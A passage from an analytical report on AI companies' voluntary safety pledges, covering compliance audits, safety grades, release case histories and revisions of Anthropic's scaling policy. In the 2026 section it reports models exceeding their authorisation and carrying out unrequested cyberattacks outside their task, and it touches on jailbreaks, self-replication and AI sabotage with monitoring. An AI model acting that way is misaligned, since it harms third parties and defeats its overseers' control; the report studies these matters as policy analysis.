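The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suggest that the pledges better fit the first group's business practices. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other companies.

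These two comparisons are almost the same, because the Forum's six members were all the July signatories except Inflection, a smaller company that scored 37 percent. The data therefore can't show whether signing early, joining the Forum or having a large staff to write reports matters most. Forum membership also helped companies score on two of the 30 indicators, but this could explain at most 7 percentage points of the 34-point gap.

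### What the scores leave out

A compliance score is the share of a rubric's indicators for which public evidence shows that a company kept its commitment. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven and still score badly. For example, it might have an excellent insider-threat programme but not disclose it because the details would help a thief.

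Scores can also be too generous. Provenance has the highest average partly because companies that made no audio or images got full marks for it. Scale AI, which mainly supplies data and testing to other developers, earned four of its 11 points this way. Wang and colleagues also gave a company credit for a helpful step even when the company was doing something else that worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

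A yes-or-no score also hides weak efforts. A year after the first pledges, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quoted Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies, as saying that most companies technically met most of the commitments, but often poorly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders to report flaws but excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. OpenAI's programme excluded all problems with its models. Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI full marks for third-party reporting. OpenAI may have widened its programme by the end of 2024, or the researchers may have used a looser standard than Stein-Perlman did.

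The pledges name self-replication, a model's ability to make copies of itself, as one of the dangers that deserve "significant attention" in testing, but Meta and Microsoft did not appear to test for it. When Transformer raised this with Meta, a spokesperson replied that the company had no specific test for self-replication but did assess whether its models could carry out cyberattacks on their own, which could be a precursor. Whether Meta broke the pledge depends on whether testing for a possible precursor counts as significant attention, and the pledge includes no standard for deciding this. Wang and colleagues gave only OpenAI and Anthropic the point for covering all the listed dangers.

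Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a pledge had changed anything. All 16 companies published their models' capabilities, but they would probably have done so anyway to attract customers. To estimate the pledges' effect, the researchers would need to score what each company was doing in June 2023 on the same 30 indicators. For future pledges, they recommend the simpler step of having companies report after six months on what they have done, and in particular on what they changed.

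### The Seoul commitments

Companies' promises around the Seoul summit in May 2024 were more specific. *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, describes two main ones. Each company would publish a safety framework that named the thresholds at which a risk became intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds. The details were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025. More companies signed after the Seoul summit, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

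Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) identified 12 signatories that had, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research nonprofit METR, lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. It treats two more as partial cases, because IBM summarised its existing practices and Samsung published a framework only for AI that runs on its devices. By these counts, 12 of 20 companies clearly kept their promise to publish a framework. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had none in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

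The promise not to cross a threshold is much harder to check, because it depends on the wording of each framework. Stelling and colleagues, working at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the 12 frameworks from 0 to 100 percent on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". Anthropic's framework scored 34 percent, OpenAI's 33 and Cohere's, the lowest, 8. The median was 18. A framework that combined the best answer to each criterion from any of the 12 would have scored 54.

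Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational, so a score of 34 percent doesn't mean that Anthropic kept a third of its promises. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, which is their most useful finding for judging the Seoul commitments. Many thresholds use words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. If a company promises not to release a model that poses a severe risk, and then releases one that gives a novice some help with a pathogen, it can say that the risk was only moderate, and nobody outside the company could prove otherwise.

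#### The missing report on Grok 4

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, but they also describe one company, xAI, that didn't follow through. xAI had committed in its framework to sharing the results of its evaluations, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer normally reports a model's tests and limits. xAI had also set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities in a draft of the framework, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks. xAI removed the thresholds from the final version, which it published in August.

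The same framework earned xAI the second-highest mark of the 12 for describing how its models might cause harm. Anyone who read the framework in June had good reason to expect xAI to publish a safety report with its next model.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. The institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas, and sent each company a survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in the areas they knew best. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades.

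| Company | Grade | Score (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | C+ | 2.66 |
| **OpenAI** | C | 2.28 |
| **Google DeepMind** | C | 2.01 |
| **Meta** | D+ | 1.32 |
| **Z.ai** | D− | 0.88 |
| **Alibaba Cloud** | D− | 0.87 |
| **xAI** | F | 0.65 |
| **DeepSeek** | F | 0.47 |
| **Mistral** | F | 0.33 |

These grades do not measure how well companies keep their commitments, because many of the indicators concern things a company may never have promised, such as endorsing an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company that promised very little and kept its word could still fail. Conversely, companies without a safety framework got a little credit for having signed safety commitments, which for Mistral and Z.ai include the Seoul promise to publish such a framework.

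*AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the previous edition in December. After that edition, OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C and xAI's from D to F, while Meta's rose from D to D+. The institute added two indicators and a new expert between the editions, so the smaller changes may have come from the grading. xAI also didn't return the survey this time, so the experts had less information about it.

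One report found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. One expert thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the report as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting alternative.

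A compliance score may not show that a developer has withdrawn commitments, and can even rise as a result. Suppose a developer makes ten promises and keeps six, for a score of 60 percent. If it then withdraws three of the four it was breaking, it keeps six out of seven, and its score rises to 86 percent although its conduct is the same. An auditor therefore has to compare each version of a policy with the one before. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often make this difficult by revising their frameworks without listing or explaining the changes.

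### What observers should expect

These audits measure what companies did and wrote, but not what anyone believed about the companies. A researcher could test whether a broken pledge lowers expectations by asking forecasters, before and after the release of Grok 4, how likely xAI was to publish a safety report with its next model.

It is easier to work out how much an audit *should* change an observer's mind. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 70 percent chance that Arden has the insider threat programme it promised. If it has one, there is a 30 percent chance that it would have published something about it. If it doesn't, it would have published nothing. The investor searches and finds nothing, so the chance that Arden kept its promise is now:

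*(0.7 × 0.7) ÷ (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3) = 62 percent*

Now suppose that Arden had promised to publish its safety tests. If it had kept that promise, the investor would almost certainly have found them, say with a 95 percent chance. Finding nothing is then much worse news:

*(0.7 × 0.05) ÷ (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3) = 10 percent*

On this reasoning, the low scores for the security of model weights should be less worrying than the missing model card for Grok 4 or the six missing Seoul frameworks, because not publishing information is strong evidence against a company only if the company promised to publish it.

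OpenAI's score of 83 percent also doesn't mean that it has an 83 percent chance of keeping its next promise, because that promise may be harder to keep. Publishing a list of a model's abilities takes little effort, while pausing development could make a company fall behind its rivals. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were among the six highest scorers on the White House pledges, and all four later weakened their promises to pause.

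## Case histories: limits on the release, sale and use of AI systems

Case histories are better evidence than audits of how rivals responded to a company's promise, because they show the order of decisions and sometimes record the reasons people gave. An audit may show only that the company kept its promise. Case histories still can't show what rivals would have done without the first announcement.

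### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote text by predicting the next word, and said it would not release the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited the risk that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. The full model had 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI published a version less than a tenth of that size and withheld the training code and data.

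This was a weak commitment. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, admitted that others could reproduce the model, and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May, as MIT Technology Review reported, it switched to a "staged release", publishing larger versions one at a time while looking for misuse. The second version came out that month, the third in August and the full model in November.

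OpenAI published a timeline of how other developers handled similar models, and Shevlane, in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, reconstructed many of their decisions from interviews. Their choices varied widely:

| Developer | Month in 2019 | What happened to its largest model |
|---|---|---|
| **Hugging Face** | May | Held back until OpenAI released its own |
| **University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI (Grover)** | May | Held back from the public, but sent to researchers who asked; published in September |
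| **Connor Leahy, a student in Munich** | June | Announced for release, then held back |
| **AI21 Labs** | August | Held back; only a small version published |
| **NVIDIA** | August | Weights held back, but training code published |
| **Two students at Brown University** | August | Published |
| **Salesforce** | September | Published |

The companies that followed OpenAI's example didn't necessarily agree with it. AI21 thought people were exaggerating the risk of fake news but deferred to colleagues who had thought hard about it. An interviewee at Hugging Face told Shevlane that it would have been unfair to publish first after borrowing so much from GPT-2, and that they expected OpenAI to release the model soon anyway. An OpenAI employee said that NVIDIA wanted to avoid bad publicity, though this is an outsider's account. OpenAI influenced these companies largely through their courtesy and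 concern for reputation, and those motives may not be enough when a rival has more to lose by waiting.

Leahy is the clearest case of someone changing his mind. He announced that he had replicated the full GPT-2 model and would publish it unless someone talked him out of it. Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, explained the risks of disinformation to him in a call, but Leahy still leaned towards publishing. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to build very capable AI safely, argued that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that developers should get used to respecting one another's caution before someone built a more dangerous model. Leahy agreed at once and did not publish his model.

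Leahy gave up less than he had expected by not releasing his model, because it turned out to be much weaker than OpenAI's. His *Addendum* to his posts says the model might still have saved someone else some computing time, and that releasing it "would undermine my overall message either way".

#### Who undermined the delay

The Brown students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their copy of GPT-2 on 22 August, two days after OpenAI released its third version of the model. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to copy, and that two master's students with no experience of language modelling had copied it. They also thought that defenders needed large models to detect machine-written text. They put the cost of training at about $50,000. Shevlane found that they had used about $500,000 worth of computing over ten attempts,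 the first of which was the best. Gokaslan thought a patient builder could copy the model for under $10,000.

Google gave free computing to students replicating the model that OpenAI had held back. All the replications that Shevlane describes ran on Google's cloud service, and he suggests a commercial reason. Code for training a large model has to suit a particular kind of chip, so Google gained if researchers wrote theirs for its chips instead of NVIDIA's. According to Gokaslan, the head of the Google programme was happy to help but asked the students to publish quietly. A few months later, another part of Google held back the weights of the company's own chatbot model.

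NVIDIA's odd compromise of publishing the training code but not the weights makes sense for the same reason. Publishing the code encouraged people to buy its chips, while publishing the weights would have brought criticism and sold fewer chips.

OpenAI's warning also attracted some of the attention that OpenAI was worried about. Leahy said the mystery around GPT-2 was part of what drew him to copying it. In OpenAI's own assessment, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported that people had discussed misuse in online forums. They thought press coverage of the first announcement had prompted these discussions, which declined by mid-May.

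#### What the delay achieved

Shevlane calls the staged release "a partial success". He estimates that a malicious person would have had to wait about four to seven months longer to download a model similar to the full GPT-2 than if OpenAI had published everything in February.

It's less clear that the delay prevented any harm. Solaiman and colleagues found minimal evidence of misuse, and the people who discussed misusing the model seemed to lack the skill to do much. When OpenAI published the full model in November, it reported that readers rated its text only slightly more credible than the previous version's (6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72). But researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't see everything that governments and sophisticated criminals were doing.

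The lack of visible misuse might mean either that OpenAI had overestimated the danger or that the delay had worked. The timing slightly supports the first explanation, because the Brown students' model had been online for more than ten weeks when OpenAI published its own, and OpenAI still had no strong evidence of misuse. An OpenAI employee admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision to release OpenAI's model.

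OpenAI was also largely unable to learn the status of efforts to replicate GPT-2, according to Solaiman and colleagues, although by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. The Grover team, for example, didn't contact OpenAI before its first release, and neither did Salesforce. Without knowing what its rivals are doing, a developer can't easily keep a promise to wait for as long as they do.

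Shevlane argues that companies can enforce a delay more easily than universities, because their managers can block a publication and their lawyers and public relations staff worry about the consequences. The 2019 cases fit this only loosely, since Salesforce published its model and the mostly academic Grover team at first did not. Shevlane also cites large models that Google and Microsoft kept back in early 2020. OpenAI had already released GPT-2 in full by then, so neither company was waiting for that release. They may have adopted OpenAI's caution as a general practice, or they may not have wanted to give competitors something expensive to build. Shevlane could not interview the researchers responsible.

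A developer that stages a release must also keep the weights secure. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service. The weights leaked 12 days later, before the company had released them, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Facial recognition

IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition on 8 June 2020. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that IBM opposed the use of any such technology for racial profiling or mass surveillance (Meyer, 2020, *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*). Two days later Amazon announced a one-year ban on police use of Rekognition, its facial recognition service, and said it hoped this would give Congress time to pass suitable rules. On 11 June Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police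 departments until a national law governed its use.

The three companies had a strong common reason to act, so the fact that they made their announcements within four days doesn't by itself show imitation. The World Economic Forum's *IBM will no longer offer facial recognition technology* (2020) notes that IBM's decision followed nationwide protests over the death of George Floyd, whom a Minneapolis police officer had killed two weeks earlier. The companies had also faced criticism for years over the accuracy of their systems. In 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems, including IBM's and Microsoft's, that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The systems were wrong about darker-skinned women up to 35 percent of the time, and about lighter-skinned men less than 1 percent of the time.

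The most likely explanation is that the protests made all three companies want to act, and that IBM's letter affected when Amazon and Microsoft did so. After IBM acted, journalists covering the story had a reason to ask the other two about their plans.

None of the three companies gave up much revenue. IBM earned little from facial recognition, and Microsoft said it wasn't selling the technology to American police anyway. Amazon had a few police customers, but Rekognition was a tiny part of its business.

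The specialist vendors, which had far more to lose, kept selling facial recognition to police. NEC and Idemia already supplied many police forces. Clearview AI, which had built its database by collecting photographs from the internet, said it would continue. By its own count, its police customers in the United States rose from about 2,400 agencies in 2020 to 3,100 in 2022. The moratoria didn't stop police from buying facial recognition, but this growth doesn't prove that Clearview won customers from Amazon, since it was growing before June 2020 and offered a different product.

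Members of Congress introduced a bill that month to stop federal agencies from using facial recognition, and the House passed a police reform bill with some limits on the technology, but neither became law. Amazon extended its moratorium indefinitely in May 2021. Five years after the announcements, Congress still hadn't passed a general law on police use of facial recognition, so Microsoft's condition for resuming sales hadn't been met.

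In 2023 The Verge and Liberty Investigates reported that IBM had signed a contract worth about £55 million to build the British government a biometrics system that would let police and immigration officers match faces. IBM replied that the system wasn't general-purpose and didn't support mass surveillance. Headlines in 2020 had suggested that IBM was leaving facial recognition, but its letter arguably allowed this contract.

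### Google's weapons pledge

Google's pledge came from a dispute with its staff. In spring 2018 thousands of employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. On 1 June managers told staff that Google would not renew the contract. Six days later Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons, other technology whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms.

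The text covered less than the dispute had, because software that finds vehicles in drone footage isn't clearly a weapon, and Google had always described its work on Maven as non-offensive. Pichai also said Google would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

Google's competitors didn't adopt the limit. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the required certifications. Amazon and Microsoft stayed in the competition. Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, said that month that the country would be in trouble if big technology companies turned their backs on the Defense Department. Microsoft won JEDI a year later, but the Pentagon eventually cancelled the contract. Palantir,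 a data analysis company that already worked for the armed forces, took over much of the work on Maven, and in May 2024 it won a Maven contract worth up to $480 million.

Google gradually returned to defence work while the pledge was still in force. In December 2022 the Pentagon divided JEDI's replacement, worth up to $9 billion, among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

On 4 February 2025, Google removed the list of AI applications it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead in AI. In place of the list, Google promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

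Several rival AI developers loosened their limits on military use in 2024. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its policies in January. In November, Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies, and Anthropic agreed to supply Claude to them through Palantir. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic later had a dispute with the department over limits on use.

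Employee pressure best explains why Google made the pledge, and the loss of business to willing rivals helps explain why it withdrew it. Google may also have been following OpenAI and Meta, since it drew less criticism by dropping its ban after they had loosened their own restrictions. The pledge kept Google out of some work for several years, but there is little sign that it kept the Pentagon from getting that work done. It may have delayed Maven while the programme changed suppliers, but estimating that delay would require the Pentagon's schedules from before and after June 2018.

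### Restricted releases in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic released its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Defenders could use it to repair their systems before attackers had anything similar.

OpenAI chose a narrower limit for GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September it announced that Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. It began releasing the model two days later, first to selected organisations and then to paying users. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full hacking abilities.

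Later that month OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. On 30 September Google announced Gemini 4 Argon with restricted initial access. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that month that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, although it had published the weights of another, Muse Glimmer, in August.

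These companies could have been copying one another, responding separately to similar dangers, or protecting their business. A company copying Anthropic might restrict a model that posed no unusual cyber risk. A company responding to the danger would restrict models when their capabilities crossed some threshold, and would mainly limit hacking. A company protecting its business would limit whatever could bring lawsuits or strain its computing capacity, including functions unrelated to security.

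Astra fits the capability explanation best. OpenAI's framework had included levels of cyber risk since 2023, and the company had treated an earlier model as "High" risk in February 2026, two months before Anthropic restricted Mythos. It then made most of Astra widely available but withheld the hacking functions. The UK's AI Security Institute also found some evidence of the danger when it tested a version of Astra before release with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The Next Web reported that the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of simulated runs. The figure for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3 percent.

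OpenAI could still have imitated Anthropic. It had seen from Mythos that a developer could restrict access to a leading model and stay in business. OpenAI might have restricted Astra in any case but learned from Anthropic how to divide trusted users from the public. Drafts of OpenAI's release plan from before April would help to show how much it took from Anthropic.

GPT-6.1 Astra posed a different problem because it could exceed its instructions. A developer can keep a model from criminals by choosing its customers, but that helps much less when the model may exceed its instructions for careful users too. OpenAI also had strong commercial reasons for caution. Its agents had already broken into another company's systems that summer, and a second such attack by a product on public sale could have been ruinous.

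Argon's limited release is the hardest to classify. Google announced it the day after the White House accord and within days of the news about GPT-6.1, when a cautious launch would have looked responsible. But companies also start with a few customers to find faults, or because they lack the chips to serve everyone. If Google widens access as soon as it has more computing capacity, it probably limited the release for commercial reasons. If it waits for better protections against hacking, the reason was probably security.

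#### What holding Mythos back cost Anthropic

In October 2026, Amodei claimed that Anthropic had given up some of its lead by holding Mythos back. If he is right, the restriction was a costly signal. But he has an interest in making the claim, and outsiders can't easily check it.

How much a restricted release weakens a company's lead depends largely on whether that lead is technical or commercial. A company can keep using a model for its own research while withholding it from customers, so its technical progress need not slow. The restriction might even protect a technical lead, because rivals can't study the model's answers or train their own models on them. The clearer loss is revenue from customers who would have paid for Mythos but chose another product instead.

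To measure that loss, an auditor would need Anthropic's forecasts of computing capacity and its release plan from before it discovered how well Mythos could hack. Suppose a company has a model ready in May but withholds it until a rival matches it in October. If the company wouldn't have had enough chips to serve the public until August, the restriction took away two months alone on the market rather than five.

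The auditor would also need sales records, to see how many customers left or never signed up. Results for Mythos and its rivals on the same tests would be needed too, to see when the first rival caught up. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic has promised to accept could examine the plans and forecasts without publishing them. It is harder to establish when rivals caught up, because OpenAI and Google may have had models as good as Mythos before they announced them.

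## Case histories: written conditions for stopping training

OpenAI decided to restrict GPT-2 after building it, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Safety frameworks set such limits in advance, and some include a rule for stopping training. Rivals can plan around such a rule before it applies, and outsiders can see when the developer changes it.

### Anthropic's first rule

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic 2023). The policy dealt with catastrophes in which an AI model directly causes something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms.

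Anthropic classified Claude 2, its best model at the time, as ASL-2, the level for models with early signs of dangerous abilities but no real capacity to cause catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks already did, or if it succeeded half the time at a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help.

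The rule for training worked like this:

1. Anthropic tests a model whenever its *effective compute* (the computing power behind it, adjusted for better methods) has quadrupled, and also every three months.
2. If the model sets off the warning test for the next level, Anthropic checks whether it already has the security that level requires. If it does, it activates that security and carries on training.
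3. If it doesn't, it pauses training and investigates whether the test was too cautious.
4. If the test was too cautious, Anthropic writes a better one, updates the policy and resumes.
5. If the model really is close to the next level, training stays paused until Anthropic has defined that level and put its security measures in place.
6. If the model has already passed the next level, Anthropic locks down the weights, and senior managers decide whether to delete them.

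Anthropic had a separate rule for release. It would not deploy an ASL-3 model until experts had tried hard to get the model to help cause a catastrophe and had failed.

The warning tests were meant to be triggered at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. Suppose the danger begins at 600 units, so the warning should come at 100. If Anthropic tests after each fourfold increase, a model that narrowly avoids the warning at 99 units is tested again at 396 and triggers it before becoming dangerous. If Anthropic tested only after eightfold increases, the next test would come at 792 units, when the model would already be dangerous.

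This margin was hard to achieve. In the October 2024 entry of its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the tests in one area had not been designed to provide the sixfold margin, and said that existing techniques couldn't predict such margins with confidence. It had also completed its most recent round of tests three days late, and it extended the testing interval from three months to six.

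In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the British government's support for such policies, said it was adopting its own unilaterally, and called the promise to pause perhaps the most notable part. It had also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. This made the promise to pause somewhat more credible, though the board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company.

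### What the policy allowed if rivals raced ahead

The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to relax its limits because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments. To avoid a "race to the bottom", it also said in a footnote that it would not lower a model's safety level on the grounds that other companies' models were just as dangerous.

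Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024. According to Williams and Freund, the second version let the company lower its safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. The company would then have to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the danger.

The change turned an exception for emergencies into one that could apply to ordinary competition. It also gave rivals less assurance, because a competitor that could expect Anthropic to stop at the threshold under the 2023 text, whatever the competitor did, could expect this under the 2024 text only if the competitor was careful too.

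### How frameworks spread

Anthropic hoped its policy would start a "race to the top", in which developers compete to improve their safeguards. Anthropic (2026) counts this as a success because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind took eight.

The table compares the first versions of five frameworks.

| Company | Date | Threshold | What happens if safeguards fall short |
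|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 19 September 2023 | Substantial help with catastrophic misuse, or early signs of self-replication | Training pauses |
| **OpenAI** | 18 December 2023 | "High" or "critical" risk in any of four areas, after safeguards | No release at high; no further development at critical |
| **Google DeepMind** | 17 May 2024 | "Critical capability levels" in autonomy, biology, hacking and AI research | The company may put release or development on hold |
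| **Meta** | 3 February 2025 | Significant help with a catastrophic attack ("high"), or making one possible that otherwise wouldn't be ("critical") | No release at high; development stops at critical |
| **xAI** | 10 February 2025 (draft) | Scores on tests of dangerous knowledge | Stronger safeguards before release, but no clear rule for stopping training |

OpenAI is the most likely case of direct imitation. In October 2023 the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit. OpenAI replied that it was writing one and explained why it preferred not to use the name "responsible scaling policy", so it knew of the idea and was responding to it.

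Anthropic credited ARC Evals, the nonprofit now called METR, with leading the development of responsible scaling policies and inspiring its own. ARC Evals wanted many developers to adopt such policies, so it might have influenced OpenAI even without Anthropic's example. The British government's request was also a cause of both companies' policies.

For the other three companies, the Seoul commitments explain the timing better. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit opened. Meta and xAI published theirs within about a week of the Paris summit in February 2025, the deadline set at Seoul. Amazon and Microsoft also published theirs that month. If the companies were only following Anthropic, it would be a strange coincidence that so many published 17 months later, just before a deadline.

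Anthropic may still have influenced Meta and xAI indirectly. The Seoul commitments included thresholds and a promise to hold back unsafe models, much like Anthropic's policy of eight months earlier. If the officials who drafted the Seoul text borrowed this structure from Anthropic, Meta and xAI were partly following Anthropic's example when they met the deadline. The drafting history could show how much came from Anthropic, from ARC Evals or from the officials themselves.

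Fewer developers promised to stop training than published a framework. OpenAI and Meta both said they would stop development at their highest level of risk, but Google DeepMind said only that it might, and xAI set no clear rule. This pattern fits a race to the top only loosely, because the promise that fewer developers adopted is the most expensive part of a framework for a company to carry out.

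Rivals adopting safeguards with commercial drawbacks would be better evidence. Anthropic says some other companies now use classifiers, as it does, to prevent help with biological weapons. These programs detect and block dangerous requests and answers. They cost money to run and sometimes annoy customers by blocking harmless requests. However, a company whose own tests showed that its model could help with a biological weapon would have a reason to install them even if Anthropic never had.

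### OpenAI's condition about rivals

OpenAI replaced its framework on 15 April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on three areas of capability, including biology and chemistry. In announcing it, OpenAI said that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". The company would first have to:

- confirm rigorously that the risks had really changed;
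- acknowledge publicly that it was adjusting its requirements;
- judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework objected to this provision.

As a conditional commitment, the provision has the advantage that OpenAI can observe its trigger, a rival's public release. It also reduces what a developer can gain from a reckless release. A company that knows OpenAI may respond by loosening its own limits can't count on keeping the customers it wins.

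The weakness of judging only the added risk is that one careless company can lower everyone's standards. Suppose Corran, a hypothetical developer, releases a model that creates a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe. Five other companies each calculate that relaxing their own safeguards would add only 1 percentage point, decide that this isn't a meaningful increase, and relax them. All five remain more careful than Corran, but together they have raised the risk to about 15 percent. Anthropic's 2023 footnote guarded against this by requiring the company to ignore the dangers of other companies' models when setting its own safety level.

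By then OpenAI was the third of the leading developers to add a condition of this kind. Anthropic had widened its exception six months earlier. In February 2025 Google DeepMind had described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and said its own use of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The companies may have copied one another's exceptions, or each may have concluded separately that it didn't want to be the only one to stop.

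### Smaller retreats before version 3

Anthropic changed its policy several times before the major revision of 2026. In 2023 it promised to define the tests for each new safety level before training a model at the level below. It dropped this promise in March 2025. It said that dangerous abilities don't develop in distinct levels, and that it would instead review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

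On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. The only insiders the standard had excluded from the threats it covered were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic no longer had to protect its weights against a skilled employee acting alone. It argued that the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model.

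Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections later that month, so it had relaxed part of the standard just before having to meet it. The reasoning may be sound, but a rival or regulator who had relied on the earlier version had only days to notice the change.

The policy seems to have changed Anthropic's behaviour. Anthropic says it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to meet the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky, who later led the major revision, argues that the company would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without something like the policy. Engineers, sales staff and outside partners had to cooperate, and the policy gave them a common goal. These accounts come from the company and one of its employees, but they describe a plausible way for a pledge to work even if no rival responds.

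### Version 3

Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. The table summarises this division as it appears in the lightly revised version of April 2026.

| Danger | What Anthropic will do alone | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons** | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
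| **Helping expert teams make new and far deadlier weapons** | Apply ASL-3 protections to more uses, and suggest policies to governments | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers |
| **Sabotage by AI systems that a developer relies on** | Report on the systems' abilities, its monitoring and the level of risk | Make a strong argument that the systems won't carry out sabotage that leads to a catastrophe |
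| **AI that can replace or greatly speed up top research teams** | Work on security, internal monitoring and tests of its models' behaviour | Make a strong argument that covers attackers backed by powerful states and the developer's own staff, including its chief executive |

Anthropic previously committed to keeping the risk from its models acceptable, whatever other companies did. It now recommends this standard to the industry, though it expects to meet the standard itself for the first and third dangers.

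One of the largest changes in Version 3 was to security. The previous version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), required Anthropic to protect a model that could dramatically accelerate AI development against theft by states. Williams and Freund point out that Version 3 includes security this strong only among its recommendations. The 2025 version also required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk from misaligned models once they could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Version 3 removed both that threshold and the requirement.

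#### What replaced the promise to pause

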